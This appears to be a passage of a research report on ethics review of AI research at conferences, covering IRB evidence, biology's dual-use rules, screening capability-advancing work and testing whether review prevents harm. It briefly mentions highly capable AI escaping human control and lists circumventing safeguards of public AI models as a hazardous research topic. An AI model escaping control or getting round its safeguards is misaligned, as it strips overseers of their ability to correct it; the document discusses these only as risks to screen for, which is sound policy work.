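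University boards are poorly equipped to carry out these early reviews. Critics of how IRBs handle security research have complained that boards lack technical expertise, and the Minnesota board decided that an experiment on the Linux developers involved no human subjects. Dirksen and colleagues (2024) proposed Federated Review Boards as a practical way to review such studies early. If universities pooled their reviewers, a board could see enough similar cases to become good at reviewing them, which a single university with two or three such projects a year cannot do. The history of the single IRB suggests that unless each university agrees in advance to accept the shared board's decision, its researchers could end up with two reviews instead of one.

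Any of these schemes would have to be selective. One hour of early review for every paper submitted to the NeurIPS 2025 main track would take a full-time reviewer about eleven years, and many more projects start than become papers.

### Biology's rules before funding

Biologists have gone furthest in reviewing possible misuse before research begins. In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a policy to replace the older rules on dual-use research of concern. It applied to federally funded research and divided risky projects into two categories. The first covered experiments on a long list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that could have one of nine specified effects, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. The second covered work that could produce a pathogen with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic.

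Under the policy, scientists had to check their own proposals against these categories when they applied for money. If a project seemed to fit, a committee at their institution would confirm it and help draft a plan to reduce the risk, which the funding agency had to approve. Projects in the second category also needed a review by the federal department, which could consider whether the government should pay for the work at all. That funding decision is much closer to a decision about misuse than any an IRB is allowed to make.

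The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the same office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also called for a halt, until a new policy was ready, to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so researchers had to plan experiments without knowing which rules would apply.

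For AI, the useful part of the 2024 policy is its initial screening. Scientists applying for funding answer a short set of specific questions, most can answer no, and only the rest go to a committee. The questions work because they name pathogens and effects. A funder of AI research could ask whether a project will build a tool for imitating real people or designing toxic molecules, but it would have to write its list from scratch and revise it far more often than the biology list. The questions would also miss everyone who pays for their own research. Biology has the same gap, and the 2025 order gave officials 180 days to propose how to oversee dangerous experiments that receive no federal money.

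## Screening work that advances AI capabilities

Most of the screens described so far pick out a few unusual papers or projects. Biologists check proposals against a list of pathogens, and program chairs search submissions for terms such as "facial recognition". But most papers at a machine learning conference are meant to make AI systems work better, so a screen for research that advances capabilities would flag much of the program.

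People who worry about research that advances AI capabilities think highly capable AI could escape human control or give far more people the means to do serious damage, and that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. The harm would come from the combined effect of many papers.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how small gains add up by training small language models with combinations of recipes and datasets released between 2019 and 2025. A recipe is a full set of choices about a model's design and training, and each year's recipe included the improvements publicly known by then. Newer recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient over the period, or about 24 percent more efficient each year. If a hundred papers contributed to each year's recipe, the average paper added about 0.2 percent. The hundred is only a guess, and the gains may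 differ for large models, but a typical paper would look harmless for any plausible number of papers.

Better data contributed even more, making training 12 times as efficient. Ethics reviewers see a fair number of dataset papers, but they look for problems such as missing consent. A reviewer could check that a new collection of text contained no private emails and never consider that it would make models more capable.

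Ordinary reviewers reward large improvements, so a conference that rejected the papers advancing capabilities the most would reject many of the papers its reviewers liked best.

### A method that halves training cost

Suppose a university group submits a method that trains a language model to the same standard with half the computation. This should be an easy case for reviewers because the gain is so large. At the pace Patel and Han measured, improvements in training recipes would take about three years to produce the same gain.

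The reviewer would first need to know whether the method works at a larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements save little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in one run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A university group can seldom afford the larger run, so neither the group nor the reviewer could tell whether its method would save a big company a tenth of the training cost or three quarters of it.

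It also matters whether the leading companies already use something similar. If they do, the paper mainly helps their competitors catch up. Companies usually keep such details secret, so a university reviewer can't find out, and a reviewer who works for one of them presumably isn't allowed to say.

Reviewers would also have to predict how people would use a method that halves the cost of training. Developers could train today's models for less, which would spread existing capabilities more widely, or spend the same amount on a stronger model. The method might also let a poorly funded university study the safety of models it could not otherwise afford to train. Even reviewers who agreed on these effects could disagree about whether faster progress is bad.

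None of the eight risk areas in NeurIPS's 2024 guidelines fits the paper. "Safety and security" comes closest, but its examples (autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes) are all specific uses. The method would count in the paper's favor under "environmental impact" because it saves electricity. A determined reviewer could have chosen "inappropriate potential applications and impact" on NeurIPS's 2023 flagging form, but an ethics reviewer would then have had to confirm or refute the concern without knowing any of the facts it depends on.

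### Risk sheets

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers the most detailed tool for weighing such work. It starts from the premise that a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if someone directs it maliciously. Researchers who improve a model's score on a safety test may have done so only by making the model smarter, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality.

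Hendrycks and Mazeika's running example is anomaly detection, which means getting a model to notice inputs unlike those it trained on. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so anyone who builds one can report progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to measure both how much a method improves the safety goal and how much it changes a standard measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Ideally, the method improves safety and leaves general ability about the same.

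Their risk sheet has fifteen questions for authors. Eight are about how the work might reduce existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and the last invites clarifications. The other six deal with the balance between safety and capabilities:

| Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Written |
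| What is one way it could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer? | Written |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | Checkbox |
| Does it help with general goals such as efficiency, scalability, reasoning or planning? | Checkbox |
| Is performance on the skill closely linked to general cognitive ability or education in people? | Checkbox |
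| Does it advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of them? | Checkbox |

Anyone submitting the cost-halving method would have to check the box for general goals, since efficiency is on the list. The sheet therefore covers a harm that the NeurIPS categories leave out. But the list also includes prediction, classification, generation and optimization, so researchers would have to check the box for most machine learning papers. NeurIPS normally asks each ethics reviewer to review no more than five papers. If only half of the 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025 had gone to ethics review for this reason, each of that year's 641 ethics reviewers would have had about 17, even with a single review per paper.

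Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the sheet for safety researchers to use on their own work, not for screening conference papers. They warned that no single answer decides whether a project reduces existential risk. They also wanted to avoid setting safety and capabilities researchers against each other, and thought capabilities researchers should concentrate on the benefits of AI.

The completed examples show how easily authors can excuse a small contribution. One is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, which Hendrycks and Mazeika helped create. In answer to the question about speeding up capabilities, they admitted that the team had contributed to capabilities research by modifying a popular software library to run the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. They still left the box for general goals empty, reasoning that similar tools already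 existed and the marginal impact was low. They were probably right about the impact, but much the same excuse appears in the 2020 paper on 3D human bodies.

Getting authors to name a risk doesn't mean they will do anything about it, either. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, where the danger is obvious. In 57 percent of them, the authors recognized that the work was dual-use, but only 15 percent reported any countermeasures. Authors who only make training cheaper have even less reason to act, and it is hard to see what countermeasure they could take apart from not publishing.

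### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered whether publishing a result does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent the misuse. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Attackers gain most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the paper, a defense exists, and they can put it in place cheaply.

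Software flaws do well on this test because programmers can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Physical locks do badly. When a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys in 2003, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI often resembles the lock problem because it exploits social habits that are hard to change. For instance, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. Detection software may not help much. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterward unless the detector trained on many of them.

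Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They do not weigh the other benefits of publishing, so their conclusion is not by itself an argument for secrecy.

Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse, but some of it applies to the cost-halving method. The leading companies might well discover the method themselves, and a hobbyist couldn't afford to train a large model even at half price. Companies and governments slightly behind the leaders would probably gain the most. Defenders could use the method too, for instance to train a system that finds software flaws, so there is no single balance between attack and defense to calculate.

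Two of their other suggestions are more useful here. Authors often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This approach suits harms that build up from many small contributions.

They also discuss assessing whole strands of research instead of single papers. A conference could then assess research on training efficiency once rather than hundreds of times. But it would be deciding whether a large part of its field should remain public, and volunteers with two weeks to read five papers each are not equipped to make that decision.

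*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a proposal for conferences, avoids such decisions. It recommends a form on which authors list foreseeable military applications, the circumstances in which they would object to the use of their work, and the conditions they would attach. Conferences would display these conditions with the paper and store them in a format that software can read. They would also encourage researchers to regard it as unethical to build on a paper in violation of its conditions.

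This could suit a paper on guiding drones, where the authors might prohibit use in weapons that operate without meaningful human control. It would help little with the cost-halving method, which has no particular military application but would make almost every application cheaper. The authors could ask people not to use it for very powerful models, but a company could write its own version from the paper's description.

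### Arguments against restricting capability research

Work on safety and work on capabilities overlap, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples show. Training a model on general data before a specific task makes it both more accurate and more robust. Some researchers regard learning what users want as a safety goal, but users prefer smarter models, so training models to satisfy users also makes them more capable. Truthfulness is partly honesty and partly accuracy, so work that makes a model more truthful can also make it more capable.

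Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can work on the safety problems that add least to capabilities, such as honesty, and measure how their work affects both safety and capabilities. This is convincing for anomaly detection, which has standard tests for both, but less so for a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, because there is no agreed way to weigh safety against usefulness. Some safety researchers also say they must advance capabilities to study the problems of more advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities, and safety researchers can study the results. That is reasonable advice for a safety researcher, but a conference also has to judge the papers of the people advancing capabilities.

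A conference could require these measurements only from authors who claim to improve safety. That would catch some exaggerated claims, but it would give safety researchers extra work and exempt the paper on the cost-halving method, which makes no such claim.

Openness can also help safety. Shevlane and Dafoe note that published research gives outsiders some view of what companies are doing, which they need to hold them to account. Regulators also need to know when training becomes cheaper, because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's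 AI safety bill SB 53. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵. If the cost-halving method stayed secret, regulators might not realize that their threshold was letting through stronger models than before. Its inventors could tell regulators privately, but a conference cannot require them to.

Reviewers would also have to forecast which methods will matter. In 2017, Google researchers presented the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, mainly as a better way to translate text. An ethics reviewer would have had little reason to object. Kaffee and colleagues cite Marchant and Pope's argument that governments should not forbid areas of science, partly because nobody can predict which advances will have harmful applications. Assessing strands of research instead of individual papers would make forecasting somewhat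 easier, since reviewers would not need to know which paper will succeed, but in 2017 they would probably have classed the transformer as translation research.

Finally, restrictions could favor large companies. If conferences stopped publishing efficient training methods, a company with hundreds of researchers could still develop its own, while universities and startups would lose a source they rely on. But large companies also use public research, and if Davidson is right about scale, they often gain more from a new method than anyone else. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

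### Where the important advances appear

A conference can screen an advance only if somebody submits it, and companies have become less willing to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former scientists at the company, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely. DeepMind responded that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that researchers learn early in the new process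 what they can publish, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

If DeepMind submitted a paper to NeurIPS after a six-month embargo, ethics reviewers would not read it until at least eight months after the researchers had finished. The company could have been using the method all that time.

This secrecy serves mostly commercial interests, not safety. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Outside safety researchers would have wanted to see those findings.

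凤凰网 reports that in December 2026 McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent growth in AI capabilities had come from better algorithms and not only from more computing power. Conference papers describe algorithms, so reviewing them may matter more to this growth than if it had come entirely from buying more chips, when review would have been almost irrelevant. How much it matters depends on how much of the progress started with published ideas and how much with companies' own unpublished ones, which McCandlish's statement does not settle. Patel and Han's results suggest that public research has contributed a good deal, at least for small models.

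METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best view of the unpublished work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had what it called "unprecedented access", including data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with staff (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research.

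Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So people who know these methods well believe that even an outside evaluator's description of the evidence could help competitors. That supports the concern about publishing capability research. It also means that some of the most consequential work is never submitted to a conference. As AI does more of the research inside companies, the share that first appears as a conference paper will probably shrink.

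Evaluators inside companies could get access to this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could learn of a cost-halving method before anyone else outside the company and see how well it works at full scale, which a conference reviewer can't do. But Anthropic is offering this access voluntarily, and it had the right to redact METR's report.

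Conference review can therefore cover only the public part of capability research, and reviewers have no good way to judge even that part. Rejecting the cost-halving paper would not stop companies from using a preprint, and it might encourage the authors to take their next idea to a company that would keep it secret. Ethics reviewers can do more good with papers that have a specific dangerous use, which they can at least assess.

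## Testing whether review prevents harm

Even if a conference chose good ethics reviewers and gave them plenty of time, its organizers might not know whether the review made anyone safer. After fifty years of IRBs, medical researchers still don't know whether the boards protect people.

To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks, researchers count heart attacks among people who take it and similar people who don't. They assign people to the two groups at random, so a large difference is very likely due to the drug. A test of ethics review would likewise need a harm that someone counts, comparable projects that went ahead without review, and a good reason to attribute the difference to the review.

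Min-Fu Tsan, who defended the current system against Pearce, has worked on this problem for years. In *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, Tsan and Puglisi (2023) describe the ideal experiment, in which half of a set of comparable projects, chosen at random, would go ahead without board review. The Common Rule forbids this, and they add that the experiment could be unethical, given what happened to research subjects before boards existed.

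### What regulators check

None of the 43 studies in Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review measured whether boards protected anyone. A larger survey of the literature, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found that 53 percent of studies looked at committees' structures and protocols and 28 percent at how long review took. Only 13 percent compared committees' performance with existing standards such as the Common Rule.

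It is hard to test whether review prevents harm, partly because no system records how often research harms people, as Rosenfeld (2020) notes in *Managing What You Can't Measure*. Rosenfeld adds that even with such records, it would be hard to credit or blame a board for the numbers. When HHS and other agencies revised the Common Rule, they considered requiring researchers to report injuries to a central federal database, but they dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the figures would mean much.

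A count of deaths can be a misleading measure of how well a review board did its job. From 2004 to 2009, a trial called SUPPORT compared two levels of oxygen for premature babies. More babies died at the lower level, and pediatricians changed their guidelines as a result. Counting those deaths would make the boards that approved the trial look bad, even though doctors at the time considered both levels acceptable. Federal officials did fault the lead university's board, but for approving consent forms that left out foreseeable risks.

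GAO concluded in 2023 that neither the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had ever assessed how well boards protect people, although federal bodies had been recommending it since 1998. The two agencies oversee the boards and inspect them to see whether they follow the regulations. FDA completed 1,599 inspections between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, and in 96 percent of them it found nothing serious enough for regulatory action. OHRP completed only 88, of which 29 were routine, and in about half of the routine ones it found that the board had broken the rules. Because the agencies use different thresholds, these figures are weak evidence of how many boards work well. The most common problems in FDA's enforcement letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures.

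GAO recommended that the agencies gather experts to examine ways of measuring effectiveness, and adopt them as appropriate. It has since marked this as implemented. According to GAO's latest update, officials held several meetings, including a public panel in October 2024 on four possible approaches, but HHS "did not implement new approaches at this time".

HHS's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP (2023), responded to GAO's recommendation by favoring more inspections, accreditation and training in the short term, but it acknowledged that these are proxies. It also warned that boards might neglect whatever the chosen measures left out, as schools do when they teach to a test. The government terminated the committee in March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that OHRP shrank that spring to about 10 employees, compared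 with about 40 at full staffing. A federal measure of effectiveness therefore looks unlikely any time soon.

### Twelve years of audits at Veterans Affairs

Tsan and Puglisi have the best data on actual harm. They used annual audits from 107 US Department of Veterans Affairs research facilities from 2010 to 2021 to track five measures, including the number of serious injuries and illnesses that were unexpected and related to the research, and the share of consent documents that were missing or unsigned. They concluded that the department's programs appeared to be effective and had improved.

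The rate of serious unexpected events fell from 1.19 per 100 audited protocols in 2010 to 0.37 in 2021, a drop of about 70 percent. The downward trend is statistically significant, but the rate varied widely from year to year. It was 0.40 in 2012, 1.13 in 2015, 0.36 in 2017 and 1.09 in 2018, so comparing only 2012 with 2018 would suggest that research had become far more dangerous. The boards themselves also decided which events were unexpected and related to the research, so their record would improve if they became more lenient.

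Missing consents fell from 0.36 percent in 2012 to 0.03 percent in 2016, then rose to 0.39 percent in 2021. Tsan and Puglisi say that none of their measures deteriorated, which is roughly true of missing consents only if you compare the first and last years. Auditors checked fewer than half as many consent documents in 2021 as in 2019, which may explain part of the rise after 2016.

The larger difficulty is that these rates have no comparison group. In about 43,000 protocol audits over the twelve years, auditors found only four protocols without the required board approval. Low rates of harm could mean that the boards work well, or that most research is safe with or without them.

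Tsan (2024), in *How Well Are We Protecting Human Research Subjects?*, suggests comparing accredited institutions with unaccredited ones, or the years before and after the revised Common Rule took effect in January 2019. Both comparisons are feasible, but they would show only whether one kind of oversight works better than another. The pandemic, which began about a year after the new rule took effect, would also complicate the second comparison.

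Even if it were legal, Tsan and Puglisi's ideal experiment would have to be very large. Suppose serious unexpected events occur in 1 percent of unreviewed projects and 0.5 percent of reviewed ones. Researchers would need about 4,700 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The unreviewed group would make up nearly a third of the VA's active human research.

### What boards talk about

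If we can't measure harm, we can still check whether boards discuss what might prevent it. In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) recorded 20 board meetings at 10 leading academic medical centers. The meetings covered 104 protocols. For each protocol, they identified the relevant Common Rule criteria that the application didn't adequately address, then checked whether the board raised them.

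| Criterion | Reviews where the application left it open | Reviews where the board never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Weighing risks against benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimizing risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable subjects | 55 | 7 (13%) |

By contrast, the boards discussed informed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and questioned it or asked for changes in 92.

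The 57 percent for risks and benefits leaves out the 13 applications that had already covered the subject well. Even with those included, in half of the 104 reviews the application did not adequately compare risks and benefits and nobody mentioned the comparison at the meeting. Lidz said in Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* that boards often take a study's benefits for granted. They may also avoid the subject because they feel unqualified. *Flying Blind* cites interviews in which some board members said they ignored their duty to assess scientific merit, and others said they did not feel able to assess it.

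Silence at a meeting doesn't prove that a board failed. Members may have read the protocol and seen no problem, or staff may have dealt with any problems beforehand. Lidz was also impressed by the thoughtful discussions and thought that a simple checklist for the chair might fill the gaps. But the boards studied were at leading institutions and had agreed to be recorded, so other boards may well do worse.

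The result is discouraging for conferences that want to screen for misuse, because judging a misuse case mostly means weighing harm against benefit. When that question was still open, boards failed to address it more than half the time. They were most reliable about consent, where there is a document to correct.

### A fake device and three boards

GAO tried a more direct test in 2008 and 2009, when its investigators invented a medical device and asked three independent boards for permission to test it on people. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that the device was supposed to help women heal after surgery. It had made-up specifications and matched several of FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators also forged the lead researcher's résumé and medical license and kept parts of the study plan vague.

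One board approved the protocol unanimously after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The application contained a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, which the board could have checked in an online database. Another board asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the protocol, but there were no results. An employee there later called the protocol "junk". A member of the third board called it the riskiest thing they had seen there.

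ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies Coast IRB, in Colorado, as the board that approved the device. Coast, which later closed, said it had relied on its members' professional credentials and had been mistaken "despite the best of intentions".

The test shows that a board could approve a dangerous, fictitious study, but not how often boards do so. With one approval in three attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. The investigators had also picked boards that asked for little initial paperwork. They never submitted a safe device for comparison, so we don't know whether the other two boards could tell a bad study from a good one or were strict with every study.

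### What defenders of boards can say

Most of what a good board achieves would be missing from its records. A researcher who wants to run another Tuskegee study knows that no board would allow it and never applies. AEREO, a research consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that it is harder to evaluate harm that review prevented than to document harm that occurred. Boards may therefore be useful even if they seldom reject a study, but their records can't confirm this, because a board that deterred nobody would also have no record of deterred studies.

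Researchers may also improve their plans before a board sees them. If they expect a question about safety monitoring, they will probably arrange the monitoring in advance. This surely happens, but it seems to have limits, since Lidz and colleagues found that only 13 of the 104 applications compared risks and benefits adequately.

The strongest argument that review boards prevent harm is that the worst abuses have become rarer. SACHRP also thought they had, though it called its evidence anecdotal. It was unsure how much credit boards deserve, because researchers are now better educated about ethics and medicine has become more open. Public attitudes also changed at about the same time as the law, after the Tuskegee scandal. I still think boards probably prevent some gross abuses, because nearly any board would reject such studies. But the decline in the worst abuses is much weaker evidence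 that boards prevent ordinary harm.

A board also cannot prevent harm that results when researchers ignore the plan it approved. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. According to Tsan, Gelsinger's liver test on the day of the infusion should have excluded him under the trial's rules, and an earlier volunteer's reaction should have stopped the trial before then.

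There is no good evidence on whether IRBs reduce harm. A study could show that review has no useful effect only if it were large enough to detect one and found none, and nobody has run such a study. AEREO notes that researchers have studied the burdens of review thoroughly but its benefits very little.

### Planting test papers at a conference

Conferences could learn more than medicine has about whether review prevents harm, partly because they can experiment more freely. Program chairs could start with GAO's method, slipping invented papers with a known danger into the submissions and counting how many the reviewers flag.

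The number of test papers they need depends on how precise the answer has to be:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the share of test papers that reviewers catch, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the chairs would need 96 papers if reviewers catch half of them, the rate that requires the most papers. The next table uses a catch rate of one in six, the rough estimate from the 2021 duplicate committees.

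| Test papers | Caught | Plausible range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 3% to 56% |
| 30 | 5 | 7% to 34% |
| 96 | 16 | 11% to 25% |
| 384 | 64 | 13% to 21% |

About a hundred test papers would give a usable estimate of the detection rate. To find out whether a new flagging form doubles that rate from one in six to one in three, the chairs would need about a hundred papers for the new form and another hundred for the current one. They would also need to include harmless papers, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

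The figures in the table hold only if each paper is a separate test. A hundred versions of the voice-copying paper would measure how well reviewers recognize voice copying, but not whether they would notice a dangerous method in chemistry. A reliable figure for each type of danger would require about a hundred papers of that type.

Even one good test paper is hard to write. If the dangerous method works, the conference has created a hazard and sent it to several reviewers. If it doesn't work, an expert may see that and rightly let the paper pass, which the test would wrongly count as a miss. The safest compromise is probably to describe an already public danger, with invented results and some essential steps missing. But reviewers may recognize a familiar danger more easily than a new one, so the test would overstate the detection rate.

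The reviewers would also be unwitting subjects of an experiment, like the Linux developers in the Minnesota study. A conference could warn reviewers when it recruits them that some papers may be tests, and let them opt out. Those who stayed would probably check papers more carefully than usual, which would raise the detection rate further. With three reviews per paper, a hundred test papers would also use 300 reviews that could have gone to real papers.

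### Repeating reviews and following papers

NeurIPS could instead repeat its 2021 experiment, which used real papers and required no deception. In that experiment, the two sets of committees flagged only three papers in common, too few for a precise estimate. Reducing the standard error to about a quarter of the estimate would take about 16 shared flags. At the 2021 rates, that would require duplicate reviews of about 4,700 papers, more than half of that year's submissions. If only a fifth of the shared flags concerned harmful applications, the same precision for those alone would require about 23,500 papers, more than the main track received in 2025.

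Duplicate committees also measure consistency, not accuracy, so they would still miss any danger that no reviewer recognizes.

The most direct method would be to follow accepted papers for several years and see whether anyone misused them. But criminals don't disclose which papers they used, and even if the police found a cloned voice, they might not be able to tell which of a hundred papers the software came from. Most of the time the study would find no misuse, but that wouldn't rule it out. If a conference followed 300 papers and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance of finding none.

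Comparing papers that had an ethics review with those that did not would be misleading. Reviewers flag the papers that look dangerous, so those papers might be misused more often even if the review helped. Publishing a list of misused papers would also show criminals which methods work.

Conferences could much more easily check whether authors kept their promises. If the voice-copying team agreed to give its model only to vetted users, someone could try to download it a year later. NeurIPS accepted only eight main-track papers conditionally in 2021, so one person could check them all in a day or two. A condition that authors ignore certainly prevents no fraud, but compliance alone would not show that a condition had prevented any.

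### Comparing drafts before and after review

A conference can also compare the submitted and published versions of a paper, as Nishi and colleagues did for flagged ICLR papers. But authors revise their papers for many reasons, so the comparison can't show which changes came from the ethics review.

Conferences could test the effect of ethics review with a randomized experiment that medicine can't run. The chairs could take papers on sensitive subjects that hadn't been flagged for ethics review and send a random half to ethics reviewers. Nobody would lose a review they would otherwise have had. People who didn't know which papers had gone to ethics reviewers could then judge whether the authors had added a real safeguard, such as restricting access to a model.

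Suppose 5 percent of authors would add a safeguard without an ethics review and 15 percent would add one after a review. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the chairs would need about 140 papers that receive an ethics review and 140 that don't. Twenty-eight ethics reviewers, a small part of the NeurIPS pool, could review the first group at five papers each.

This is the most promising of these methods, but it has limits. A safeguard in the final version may prevent no harm if the original code is still online. If the chairs noticed a paper that looked seriously dangerous while choosing the sample, they would have to send it to ethics review whichever group it belonged to, so the experiment would provide little evidence about the worst cases.

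That comparison would also miss deterrence, because authors in both groups would have finished their papers under the same rules. To measure deterrence, a conference could choose some sensitive subjects at random, announce a year ahead that every paper on them would get an ethics review, and see whether submissions on those subjects changed more than submissions on the rest. With only a dozen or so subjects to choose from, this test could detect only a large effect.

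## A review process built from the evidence

Nobody has shown that ethics review at conferences prevents harm, but next year's program chairs still need a process, and the existing figures at least show where the current one fails. They suggest adding a separate seven-step screen for misuse. Reviewers would still use ordinary ethics flags for problems they can see in the paper itself, such as missing consent. The screen would exclude research that only makes AI more capable, because reviewers have no good way to judge it.

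### Step 1: a short list of hazardous topics

The chairs should publish a list with the call for papers. Biology's oversight rules were workable because they combined named pathogens with named effects, so most scientists could quickly tell that their project did not qualify. A machine learning conference could start with something like this:

| Subject | Effect that brings a paper under the screen |
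|---|---|
| Voices and faces of real people | Makes a convincing imitation cheaper or easier |
| Molecules and proteins | Helps someone find or make highly toxic or infectious ones |
| Software flaws | Lets a program attack working systems with little human help |
| Safeguards on AI models | Gets around the safeguards of a model in public use |
| Recognizing people | Picks out members of a persecuted group |

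The second column matters most because papers on the same subject can have different effects. A paper on detecting cloned voices shares its subject with a paper on cloning them, but only the cloning paper has the listed effect.

The main alternative is a broad definition of dual use, like the one Kaffee and colleagues proposed, which would not need yearly updates. But when language researchers rated their own work for vulnerability to misuse, no area was clearly safe, so under a broad definition the chairs would have to check most of the program.

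A dozen specialists could probably draft the list in two days and revise it once a year. It will miss new dangers. Before 2022, for example, hardly anyone would have thought to list software that predicts toxicity. The review form should therefore include a "misuse" box where ordinary reviewers can flag dangers that are not on the list, and each year's revision should start with the papers they flagged.

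### Step 2: a search of every submission

At present, a dangerous paper gets an ethics review only if one of its few reviewers notices the danger. When two committees at NeurIPS reviewed the same submissions in 2021, they mostly flagged different papers, and late keyword searches found some that every reviewer had missed. A keyword search of every submission on the day of the deadline would give specialists two more months to review the papers it found.

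Suppose a conference receives 21,575 submissions, as the NeurIPS main track did in 2025, and one in a thousand is dangerous. That makes about 22 dangerous papers. Only the number of submissions is a real count. The other inputs are assumptions:

- **Flags** catch 16 percent of dangerous papers and wrongly mark 3 percent of the rest. The 16 percent is a rough estimate from the duplicate committees for ethical issues of every kind, and may be too high for misuse.
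- **A search** catches 80 percent and wrongly marks 1 percent of the rest. These are targets that no conference has yet reached.
- **Review** takes six hours per selected paper, three for each of two specialists.

| | Flags | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous papers caught | 3.5 | 17.3 |
| Dangerous papers missed | 18.1 | 4.3 |
| Harmless papers marked | 647 | 216 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| Reviewer hours | 3,900 | 1,400 |

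The search's precision, the share of marked papers that are dangerous, is 17.3 / (17.3 + 215.5), or 7.4 percent. The search would find five times as many dangerous papers as the flags with about a third of the work. But it would also mark more than twelve harmless papers for each dangerous one, so nobody should treat a mark as an accusation.

The base rate is the least certain of these numbers, so it is worth varying:

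| Share of papers that are dangerous | Caught by flags | Precision of flags | Caught by search | Precision of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34.5 | 5.1% | 172.6 | 44.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.5% | 17.3 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.05% | 1.7 | 0.8% |

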